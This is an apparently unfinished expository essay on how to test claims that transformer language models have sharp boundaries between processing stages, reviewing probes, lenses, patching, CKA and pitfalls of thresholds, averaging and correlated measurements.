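# How to show that a transformer has a sharp boundary between two processing stages

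## Layers, the residual stream and the proposal that they form stages

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers find that early, middle and late layers behave differently, and they often group the layers into stages. Some argue that one stage ends and the next begins at a particular layer.

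That stronger claim is that there is a boundary, a depth at which the kind of processing changes. Many plots seem to show boundaries, but they are hard to interpret, partly because a transformer's architecture gives some reason to expect gradual change.

### How a transformer produces a prediction

The models at issue are decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the text can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred to many thousand numbers, called its embedding. The layers then update that vector one after another. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update at layer $l$ as

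$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector entering the layer and Norm rescales it. Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. Some model families, such as Pythia, run attention and the MLP in parallel. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

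What matters most for questions about stages is the plus sign in the third line. No layer replaces the vector; each one adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After $L$ layers it is simply the embedding plus everything the layers have written:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

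Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The vectors before and after any one layer therefore usually share most of their content.

A rough calculation shows how much smaller a later layer's contribution might be relative to the residual stream. Suppose every layer added a vector of the same length, in a direction unrelated to the others. The stream's length would then grow with the square root of the number of vectors added, and the 64th vector would be about an eighth as long as the sum it joined. Training can offset this by giving later layers larger weights, though Csordás and colleagues note that most training runs penalise large weights. Gradual change is therefore the default, but the architecture doesn't enforce it. A single layer can write a very large vector, and a later layer can respond abruptly to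 a quantity that has built up slowly.

### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the residual-stream vectors from one layer. It might predict whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain this information in an easily readable form, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

The logit lens gives a provisional next-token prediction at every depth by skipping the remaining layers and applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate vector. It can fail badly, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens first passes the vector through a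 linear map and offset for that layer, trained so that the prediction matches the model's final output.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers. The researcher runs the same inputs through the model, records which inputs have similar vectors at each layer, and scores how closely the two patterns of similarity match, from 0 to 1. The scores for all pairs of layers form a square map, on which a run of layers that are similar to each other appears as a block.

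Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a cloud of vectors locally, and researchers estimate it from distances between near neighbours. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found values of the order of ten in five models whose vectors have 4,096 entries. In four of the five, all with 32 layers, the values were high from about layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, they were high from about layer 17 to layer 23.

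The remaining two tools change the model's computation while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over a dataset. If the output gets worse, it depended on that component. Patching overwrites an internal state with the state from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving a state from "The Louvre is in" and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". A shift in the model's prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris" indicates that the patched state carries information about the landmark, since the prompts are otherwise the same.

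### The four-stage hypothesis

The best-known stage proposal comes from Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones, and found that models kept most of their original top predictions unless the change was in the first or last few layers. This led them to look for different functions at different depths. The June 2025 revision covers five model families, from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposes a function for each stage and a set of signs for recognising it.

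| Stage | Proposed function | Observable signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into representations of whole words and entities | Severe damage from deleting or swapping layers; attention does much of the work |
| 2. Feature engineering | Build up features that depend on context | Little progress towards the next-token prediction, while probe accuracy and the effect of patching rise |
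| 3. Prediction ensembling | Convert those features into plausible next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the output distribution begins to narrow |
| 4. Residual sharpening | Remove obsolete features that add noise | Suppression neurons appear; the distribution narrows as MLP outputs grow |

The name of the first stage is older than the hypothesis. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces it to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" although the model received the word as "Libert" and "arian". Two kinds of MLP neurons mark the last two stages. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens in the vocabulary, and suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few.

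The signatures differ from stage to stage, so no single curve shows all three boundaries. At least three measurements support the transition from stage 2 to stage 3. Linear probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers and worse after them, although their accuracy is only roughly 52% to 63% on a task where guessing gives 50%. The entropy of the logit-lens prediction, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, stays high through the early and middle layers and then falls. Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint.

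These measurements suggest that something new begins in the middle of the model, but the curves mostly bend there rather than jump. Lad and colleagues describe the fall in entropy as a steady decline. In the 2024 version, they put the peak in prediction neurons at around 85% of depth, which is about eleven layers after the midpoint of a 32-layer model. However, they also note that their curves average over many tokens. If the change were abrupt but came at a different layer for each kind of token, the average would still look smooth.

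The blocks of similar layers in the CKA maps of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B may not be processing stages, because a block could be a run of layers that each change the representation little and have no common task. Lad and colleagues take the blocks as a sign that the layers within each one share a kind of computation. But *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026), which studies what pairs of layers compute only in combination, reports that across seven models the pairs with more similar representations tended to show less of this joint computation.

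### How the wording changed

In the abstract of the first version, from June 2024, Lad and colleagues wrote that the second half of the model begins with a "phase transition", a physics term for an abrupt change of state such as freezing. In the body, they used the term for the point where the gap between the provisional and the final prediction starts to close. They dropped the phrase from the revised abstract, and in the corresponding passage of the revised text they described a qualitative shift around the midpoint. In both versions, they warned that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy or approximate and that more than one stage can be active at the same depth.

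The later conference abstract, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, goes a little further in the same direction, replacing the June 2025 abstract's "framework" with a "hypothesis" and renaming the fourth stage residual calibration. The new name fits the data better, since the first version had reported that the output distribution sometimes widens in the final layers of Pythia models.

Later papers have not always been as cautious. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites the 2025 version to support its statement that layers show behaviours that "change sharply in depth". It then adopts a rival three-stage scheme, in which layers first mix information across tokens, then compress the residual stream, and finally refine the prediction. Other three-part schemes divide the layers differently. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026)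 places its boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of depth in all three models it covers. These round fractions look more like a convenient description than an estimate. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) names the stages exploration, selection and refinement, but presents them as coarse descriptions and states that they are not layer boundaries identified from data.

### The case for gradual refinement

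The main alternative to distinct stages is iterative refinement, the view that every layer nudges a provisional prediction a little closer to the final one. Belrose and colleagues set out the theory, which Jastrzębski and colleagues had first developed for image classifiers. Write $F_j$ for everything layer $j$ adds and $\mathcal{L}$ for the prediction error, or loss, that results from decoding a vector directly. To a first approximation,

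$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} \left\langle F_j(h_j), \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} \right\rangle$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training lowers the total loss, so it should make each layer's addition point against the gradient. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 6.9B, the addition at every layer opposed the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with cosine similarities never above 0.05 in size, but it was far stronger than chance. For random vectors in a space this large, the 5th percentile of cosine similarity was −0.0006.

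This is good evidence that every layer updates the residual stream in a direction that lowers the loss. It is weaker evidence against stages, because a layer can lower the loss by joining word pieces or by promoting a particular next token, and the test does not distinguish between them. The approximation also assumes small updates, so it is least reliable at layers that make large ones, and an abrupt boundary might be at such a layer.

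A second result from the same paper bears more directly on boundaries. Belrose and colleagues compared the spread of residual-stream vectors between layers of Pythia 12B and found that the early layers differed from the rest because two dimensions take extreme values starting at layer 4. When those two were removed, the remaining thousands of dimensions changed smoothly with depth. On this measure, then, the abrupt change at layer 4 involves very little of the stream.

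Refining a prediction across layers can involve replacing the early guess entirely. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with 33% at the output. Later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses. On multiple-choice tasks, they saw two phases. The permitted answers rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the model, and the model then chose among them. A model might refine its predictions gradually on ordinary text and still show a fairly distinct switch on a narrow task.

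Csordás and colleagues also find evidence of both stages and refinement. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops markedly near the middle. At about the same depth, the layers go from partly erasing what is in the stream to reinforcing it. The researchers call this a phase transition, but they conclude that the second half of the network only makes incremental adjustments to the prediction. On that reading, there are two stages, and the second is refinement. The measurements come from ten maths problems, so the transition may occur at a different depth on other text.

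### Why it matters when choosing a layer

Many practical methods require someone to pick a layer. The exact choice matters much more if the boundary is sharp, meaning that the change is complete within a layer or two however deep the model is, because a choice that is off by two layers could land in the wrong stage. If the change is gradual, neighbouring layers are close substitutes. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens results give some support to gradual change, since a map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. But the loss was larger when they applied a map from layers with the two extreme dimensions to earlier layers without them.

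Some fine-tuning methods have begun to treat layers as forming stages. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) divides the layers into conceptualization, reasoning and textualization, and splits the reasoning layers into active and idle ones for each task. Such a scheme has to assign every layer to one stage. If the change between two stages is spread over ten layers, the assignment of those ten is close to arbitrary.

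Pruning, which removes layers so that a model takes less compute to run, carries a similar risk. Csordás and colleagues cite work in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers. This had little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but harmed performance in mathematics. Someone who concluded from MMLU that the later layers only refine the answer would have removed layers that other tasks need. Order also matters when editing a stored fact, because a change made after the layers that use the fact would come too late.

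The choice of layer can determine whether a probe or monitor gives a meaningful reading. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) tested probes for whether a model's answer is correct, and the best layers fell between 56% and 70% of depth in five models. The search did not include shallower layers, so the best layer could be earlier. In Llama-3.2-1B, the selected layer was the shallowest one tried, layer 9 of 16. The standard probe direction at that layer was anti-correlated with correctness, so a monitor using it would have tended to score wrong answers above right ones.

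## Stating a boundary claim precisely enough to be wrong

The claim "There is a transition around the middle of the model" is hard to refute, because most measurements that change with depth change somewhere near the middle. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) has a similarly loose hypothesis, that models transform their representations in an interior stage. Qwen models had a fairly clear middle band, while Gemma3-12B-Base had a broad profile that rose and fell several times. The paper counts Gemma as support too, because the hypothesis doesn't require the stage to be "perfectly contiguous or centered". Only a profile with its strongest signals in the outermost layers would have contradicted the hypothesis.

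A testable claim needs a location, a width and a scope, but published claims often give only a location. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a "sharp phase transition near the middle layers", after which layers reinforce existing features instead of erasing them. It also places a transition in the intermediate predictions where their KL divergence from the final output (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) has fallen to half its maximum. But every curve that falls from a positive value to zero has a half-maximum, whether the fall takes one layer or thirty, so this rule gives a location without testing whether the transition is sharp.

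### Location and width

A convenient way to write down both is the logistic curve,

$$f(l) = a + \frac{b}{1 + \exp(-(l - t)/s)}$$

where $l$ is the layer, $a$ the starting level, $b$ the total change, $t$ the location and $s$ a scale that sets how gradual the change is. The curve has completed 10% of its change at $t - s\ln 9$ and 90% at $t + s\ln 9$, so its width is $2s\ln 9$, or about $4.4s$. A change that takes two layers has $s \approx 0.45$. With $s = 4$ it takes nearly 18 layers, although the location can be exactly the same.

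Four shapes are easy to confuse on a plot. In a step, one layer produces the whole change and the curve is flat on either side. A steep sigmoid is also flat on both sides but takes a few layers to change level. A ramp climbs at a constant rate between two corners, so its 10–90% width is 80% of its length. At a kink, the slope changes but the value doesn't jump, as in $a + c\max(0, l - t)$. It has a location but no width, because the curve never settles at a second level.

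Kinks need particular care because people often describe them as transitions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied lenses to protein models, which process amino-acid sequences much as language models process text. In the larger ProGen2 models, the KL divergence from the final output stayed fairly steady at first and then gradually declined. Something may well begin where the decline starts, but the curve doesn't show one regime replacing another within a few layers, even though a logistic fit would still return values for $t$ and $s$.

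### Scope

The layer where a boundary appears can depend on the token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched the residual stream at every text token and layer of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. At the token that names a shape, the residual stream carried the request up to layer 19 and, around layer 20, an intermediate state that the paper calls a pointer. The pointer took effect at a later colon token in layers 23 to 29. From layer 30 on, patching the colon copied the other prompt's answer letter. A claim that the whole model switches at layer 20, or at layer 30, would therefore be wrong for one of these two tokens.

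The width of a boundary can differ between models even when the stages occur in the same order. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how 12 models assemble words split into two tokens. In every model, attention first reads the other piece of the word, and MLPs then produce the combined representation. Some models complete both stages within about five layers, while others spread them over layers 5 to 12. In Bloom-7B1, the reading stage fades over more than 15 layers. These results support a general claim about order but would contradict one about width.

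The choice of prompts also limits the scope of a boundary claim. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result concerns the difference between the two prompts used and gives no information about behaviour on other prompts.

With all of this specified, a claim contains numbers that could each turn out to be wrong. Here is an example with invented numbers: "In Llama 3.1 8B, on key-value questions in one fixed format, the effect of overwriting the question word falls from 90% to 10% of its initial size within two layers. The fall is centred between layers 14 and 16, and this holds separately for at least nine prompts in ten."

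### Three things that can change

A claim should also specify whether the change is in what a state contains, what a tool can read out of it, or what the model does with it.

Claims about what information the states contain are the hardest to test. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so the states of all tokens at one layer determine the states at every later layer. As a whole, the states can lose information about the prompt but not gain it, although a single token's state can gain information from other tokens through attention. So "the answer appears at layer 15" has to be a claim about a particular token or about the form the information takes.

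What can be read out of a layer depends on the decoder. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can recover it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. If a linear probe fails at layer 11 and succeeds at layer 12, the information may have first appeared at layer 12, or it may have been present earlier in a form the probe couldn't use.

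How well a probe can decode information from a state can differ sharply from how much that state causally affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little information about the count. In Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe could tell two kinds of task apart perfectly at all 32 layers, while the causal effect centred on layer 5. The probe seems to have scored perfectly by detecting words specific to each task, which it can do at any depth.

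Models also differ in this respect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could recover a word's category in all four models tested. In Qwen3 14B, though, the directions the probes used often had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

Even when readout and use both change, they can change at different depths. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that on one multiple-choice task, patching the output of layer 24 in Olmo 7B Instruct changed the predicted answer. Patching earlier layers didn't change it, and patching later ones couldn't undo the change. Projection onto the vocabulary, as in the logit lens, showed the choice emerging only over the remaining layers, so someone who used the lens alone would put the decision too late.

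### Tests that guarantee a change

The design of the test determines the value of many depth curves at the first or last layer. The logit lens is the simplest case. After the last layer, its prediction is the model's output, so the divergence between them must be zero. The divergence is normally well above zero at the start, so it has to fall somewhere.

If two prompts end in the same token, the effect of copying that token's state from one prompt into the other is known in advance at both ends of the network. Before the first layer, copying changes nothing, because the two embeddings are identical. After the last layer, it transfers the answer completely, because that state alone determines the output. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, copied the last token's state at each layer in turn in 18 models, between prompts with different stories and different retrieval questions,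 such as which city the story takes place in.

The result of copying at the layers in between was not guaranteed. In Pythia 2.8B, copying the state at layer 15 or 16 made the model answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. Accuracy on this combined task rose from chance to its full level between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor doubt that the model processes the question in a single layer. They suggest that much of the processing happens earlier, at the question's own tokens, and that attention then carries the result to the last token. If so, accuracy jumps because the information has arrived there, not because the model has changed how it processes it.

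*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) used a similar exchange in models that handle images and text. States from correctly answered prompts repaired all the wrong answers from about 60% of depth onward, and states from wrongly answered prompts first did damage at about 64%. The first figure marks where one curve stops rising and the second marks where another starts falling, so the small gap between them doesn't show how narrow either transition is.

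Masking is a third case. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) stopped models from attending to their instructions and examples from a chosen layer onwards. Performance must reach its normal level as that layer moves later, because a mask that starts after the last layer changes nothing. The informative result is how early this happens. It happened around layer 25 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and layers 13 to 15 in the Llama models.

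*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) uses a measure whose endpoints are also fixed in advance, though less obviously. The study took pairs of prompts that differ only in a keyword, such as one specifying which field of a record to return, and swapped the keyword's state at each layer of three Llama models. The share of answers that flipped was high in early layers and then fell to near zero, which the paper describes as a sharp handoff from reading the instruction to carrying it out. But swapping the keyword before the first layer is the same as running the other prompt, and swapping its state after the last layer can't affect the answer, so the flip rate has to fall from high to zero in any model that can do the task.

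Their control has a similar weakness. They also swapped states at words in the content, which is identical in both prompts, and no answers flipped. But in their examples the content comes before the keyword, and in a decoder-only model a later word can't affect the states at earlier ones. The swapped states were therefore identical, so swapping them could not have flipped any answers.

All these tests will show some change across the layers, so only its location and width are informative. If a measure rose evenly over 32 layers, its 10–90% width would be 25.6 layers. A claimed boundary should be far narrower than that.

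### How thresholds and averages alter the width

Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B, and its margin (the logit of B minus the logit of A) rises evenly from −4 to +4 over 32 layers. No layer does anything special, since each adds 0.25. Yet three ways of plotting the process give very different impressions:

| Measure | What the plot shows |
|---|---|
| Top answer | Flips from A to B within one layer, just after layer 16 |
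| Probability of B | Takes about 18 layers to go from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Margin | Takes all 32 layers to complete its change |

The probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so it changes fastest when the margin is near zero. The steepness of the probability curve therefore depends on how confident the model becomes. If the margin rose just as evenly from −20 to +20, the probability would go from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 3.5 layers. A more confident model would appear to have a sharper boundary even if the rise in its margin were spread across the layers in the same way.

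Heimersheim and Nanda show the same effect in GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, the margin rises modestly but the probability jumps. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15 as it crosses whole-number thresholds. The choice of measure can also change which token seems to matter. In a factual-recall test on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the patching effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when measured as a logit difference.

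Strict rules can shift the location too. Gupta and colleagues defined the transition on multiple-choice tasks as the first layer where all the top-ranked tokens are permitted answers. The rule worked well for three models but not for Llama3-8B, where a single top-ranked token that wasn't a permitted answer was enough to delay the measured transition. On a sentiment task, "neutral" stayed among the model's top tokens although the only options were positive and negative. On MMLU, one of the option letters sometimes appeared in lower case.

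Averaging over prompts can make sharp changes look gradual. Suppose each of one hundred prompts steps from 0 to 1 at a single layer, and those layers are spread evenly from 10 to 20. The average at any layer is the share of prompts that have stepped by then, so it climbs in a ramp, taking eight layers to go from 0.1 to 0.9. If the steps clustered around layer 15 instead, the average would be a smooth sigmoid, even though each prompt still changes at a single layer.

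The values for individual prompts distinguish the two cases. At layer 15, a hundred separate steps leave about half the prompts at 0 and half at 1, while a gradual change on every prompt puts them all near 0.5. Averaging over tokens or components can hide differences between them in the same way. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* suggests that processing is more varied and less synchronised than averages over a layer imply.

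A flip rate hides any gradual change within a prompt, because each answer either flips or doesn't, and averaging over prompts then spreads the flips over depth. The width of Pola and Balasubramanian's curves therefore reflects how much the crossing point varies between prompts, and gives little information about how abruptly the model changes on any one of them. They fitted a step to each curve, but a step fit returns a location even for a straight ramp.

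### Rival explanations

A jump on a plot has several possible causes besides a boundary, and a smooth curve doesn't rule out a boundary. Each explanation makes at least one testable prediction.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Sharp boundary in processing | Continuous measures change within one or two layers on individual prompts, at similar depths, and interventions have different effects on either side |
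| Gradual change seen through a threshold | The top answer jumps while the margin climbs steadily, and moving the threshold moves the location |
| Sharp changes at different depths | The average is smooth, but individual prompts or tokens step |
| Change of format | A fixed reader shows a jump, while a reader fitted to each layer shows little change |
| A few extreme dimensions | The jump disappears when those dimensions are removed |
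| Arrival at the measured token | The last token changes abruptly, while other tokens carry the same information earlier |
| Fixed ends | Networks known to lack a boundary give a similar curve |
| Several regions, or none | The measure has several peaks, or the layers that matter are not adjacent |

Belrose and colleagues give evidence for two of these. The spread of residual-stream vectors often changes sharply at the final layer, so the logit lens may misread earlier states with much the same content. Their tuned lens reduces this problem. Their Pythia 12B result is an example of a jump caused by a few extreme dimensions. For the last row, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes the view that the relevant layers need not be adjacent.

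More than one explanation can hold at once, but a researcher can narrow them down by stating in advance which result would count against the boundary. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) comes closer to this than most papers. It places a switch from a "silent" to a "decisive" phase at layer 18 of Llama3-8B, and reports that removing layer 17 does much more harm than removing layer 19. Equal harm would have counted against a special role for the transition, but a difference between two nearby layers doesn't establish how wide the transition is.

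### Concepts that form in several regions

The most developed case for extended change comes from Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, published in May and heavily revised in August. It covers 35 models from eight families and seven concepts, including negation, causation and credibility. For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts and measured how far apart the two groups of states were at each layer:

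$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A^{(l)} - \bar{h}_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}}$$

The ratio divides the distance between the two group averages by the typical spread within a group. A concept allocation zone is a stretch of layers around a peak in this curve, bounded by the valleys on either side. Models averaged 2.20 zones per concept. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, credibility peaked weakly at layer 9 and strongly at layer 45.

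A zone's length does not measure how many layers a change takes. Henry's method assigns every layer to a zone, and if it finds no distinct peak, it returns one zone covering the whole model. A perfect one-layer step from a low level to a high one would therefore produce a zone as long as the network. The number of zones is more informative, but it depends on the minimum height for counting a peak. In GPT-2 XL, lowering that threshold from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum raised the total number of zones across the seven concepts from 7 to 10.

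The directions that separate the two groups are better evidence for several regions. In 34 cases with more than one peak, the cosine similarity between the shallow and deep directions averaged 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, so the later peak is not just a stronger version of the earlier one. The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the change between them was an abrupt phase transition. Henry withdrew that description after a separate check showed that the valleys didn't reliably coincide with rotations of the direction. The revised paper leaves open whether there are two representations or one that rotates gradually.

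The location of a concept depends on how location is defined. Henry had predicted that concepts would appear in a similar order across models. The median rank correlation with the overall order was 0.05 when each concept was located at its highest-scoring zone, but 0.43 on the same data when it was located at its tallest peak. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a companion paper, reports that a concept's direction may still be rotating at the layer where separation peaks, so the layer where a concept is easiest to detect may not be where its representation has settled.

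These results mostly concern readout. Henry also removed the separating direction at particular layers, and the groups moved closer together, but this intervention removes the quantity that defines the zones. In a small test of next-token predictions, intervening at the peaks had no more effect than intervening at matched control layers. None of the seven predictions Henry published before the main analysis was confirmed, though they were specific enough to fail. The work is still good evidence that a concept's separability often has more than one peak.

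### A bend described as a phase transition

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) reach a much stronger conclusion from less evidence. They studied two object detectors, one of which also uses language. They trained linear probes at each layer of the decoder, which produces the detections, to reproduce the detector's own predictions of each object's class and location. Probe accuracy started below its final level, fell until some intermediate layer, and then rose steeply. They call this a phase transition in which representations "abruptly shift" from generic features to task-specific ones.

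The dip is interesting because nothing in the test requires accuracy to fall before it rises. The rise is less interesting, since the system computes its predictions from the last decoder layer and probes trained to match those predictions should do best there. The proposed transition is marked by the turning point where accuracy stops falling and begins to rise, but a curve that changes slowly throughout can also have a turning point. Nandigramwar and colleagues give no width for the transition, no uncertainty for its location and no comparison with a network that lacks it.

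Their conclusion is also broader than their evidence supports. For classification, the pattern appeared only on datasets with many categories, yet they describe it as a fundamental property of hierarchical learning. Their theoretical argument is that a phase transition must occur because a network with only linear layers could not compress or combine features in the required way. At most, this would show that non-linear layers are necessary, not that the change is abrupt. If non-linearity were enough to guarantee a phase transition, every working transformer would have one, whatever its probe curves looked like.

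## Choosing measurements whose agreement adds evidence

Researchers usually support a boundary claim by plotting several measurements against depth and showing that they all change near the same layer. This agreement is stronger evidence if the measurements could have gone wrong independently. If one quirk of the model can change all of them, their agreement may add little to the evidence from a single measurement.

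### When agreement counts

Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis. Wimsatt (1981) showed in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that if $m$ methods each give a wrong result with probability $p_0$, and their failures are independent, they all fail together with probability $p_0^m$. Three tools that each show a false boundary 20% of the time would all do so 0.8% of the time if their failures were independent, but 20% of the time if they always failed together.

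Real tools usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose $k$ tools each estimate the location of a boundary, their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The average of the $k$ estimates then has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)r)/k$. Since the average of $n$ independent tools has variance $\sigma^2/n$, the $k$ tools are worth

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

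independent ones. Three tools with $r = 0.9$ are worth 3/2.8, or about 1.07. Adding more tools of the same kind hardly helps, because $n$ can never exceed $1/r$, which here is 1.11. With $r = 0.5$, three tools are worth 1.5.

$r$ is the correlation between the tools' errors, not between their curves. Two excellent tools would give highly correlated curves even if their errors were unrelated, because both would follow the real boundary. Measuring $r$ requires networks in which the boundary's true location is known, so a researcher usually has to judge it from how the tools work.

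That judgement can go badly wrong, as one of Wimsatt's examples shows. In 1978 the biologist Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups. The models came from different biologists, some sympathetic to the idea and some sceptical, and most of their simplifying assumptions differed. Almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But Wade also found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker, and every model contained at least three of them. In Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overwhelm individual selection. Wimsatt calls such misleading agreement illusory robustness.

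Tools that look different don't necessarily provide independent evidence. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* argues that evidence can come from different materials, assumptions or theories and still lack the independence that a robustness argument needs. Soler, introducing a volume that reprints Wimsatt's chapter, asks whether it is enough for two arguments to differ in one background assumption or whether they must have none in common.

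Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, considers full statistical independence the wrong requirement. On this account, a new method adds evidence if the favoured hypothesis predicts the same result again while some rival not yet ruled out predicts a different one. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water, then saw the same motion with pollen from other plants and later with powdered minerals. These experiments were nearly identical and could have shared many faults, but each new one ruled out an explanation, such as the unusual shape of the first pollen or a vital force in living matter. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account where the methods are theoretical models. Measurements on a network are closer to Brown's experiments, so I take those limits to matter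 less here.

If a researcher's remaining worry is that one odd token causes the jump, recomputing the same measure without that token is more useful than adding two sophisticated new measures that include it.

### Three curves with one cause

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, give an unusually clear example of agreement with a known source. They tracked three quantities across depth:

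- The norm, or length, of the residual-stream vector at the first position, which usually holds a marker for the beginning of the text. At certain layers this vector acquires a massive activation, meaning that a few of its entries become enormous.
- The sink rate. Each attention layer contains many heads, which separately weight the earlier positions. The sink rate is the share of heads that place at least 30% of their attention, on average, on the first token.
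- The entropy of the representation. The token vectors of one prompt form the rows of a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_j$, and the entropy is $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ with $p_j = \sigma_j^2/\sum_i \sigma_i^2$. It is low when most of the total squared length lies along a few directions.

In six models, on 7,500 maths word problems, the norm and the sink rate rose sharply and the entropy fell sharply at about the same layers. Code, prose and harder maths gave similar curves. The pattern also appeared in models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, though the researchers tested those on only one prompt. Across the six models, the correlation of layer-to-layer changes in the norm averaged −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. Llama 3 8B weakened these averages because its first token's norm is already very large at almost every layer and so changes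 little between layers.

A reader could take this for three separate signs of a boundary, one from vector lengths, one from attention and one from geometry. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the first forces the third. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token's vector $x_0$, let $R$ be the sum of the squared norms of all the others, and let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$. Then

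$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

The largest squared singular value of $X$ is the maximum of $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ over unit vectors $v$. When $v$ points along $x_0$, the first token contributes $M$ and the squared projections of the others add up to $\alpha R$, so the maximum is at least $M + \alpha R$. Since $\alpha$ is never negative, the top direction must hold at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total.

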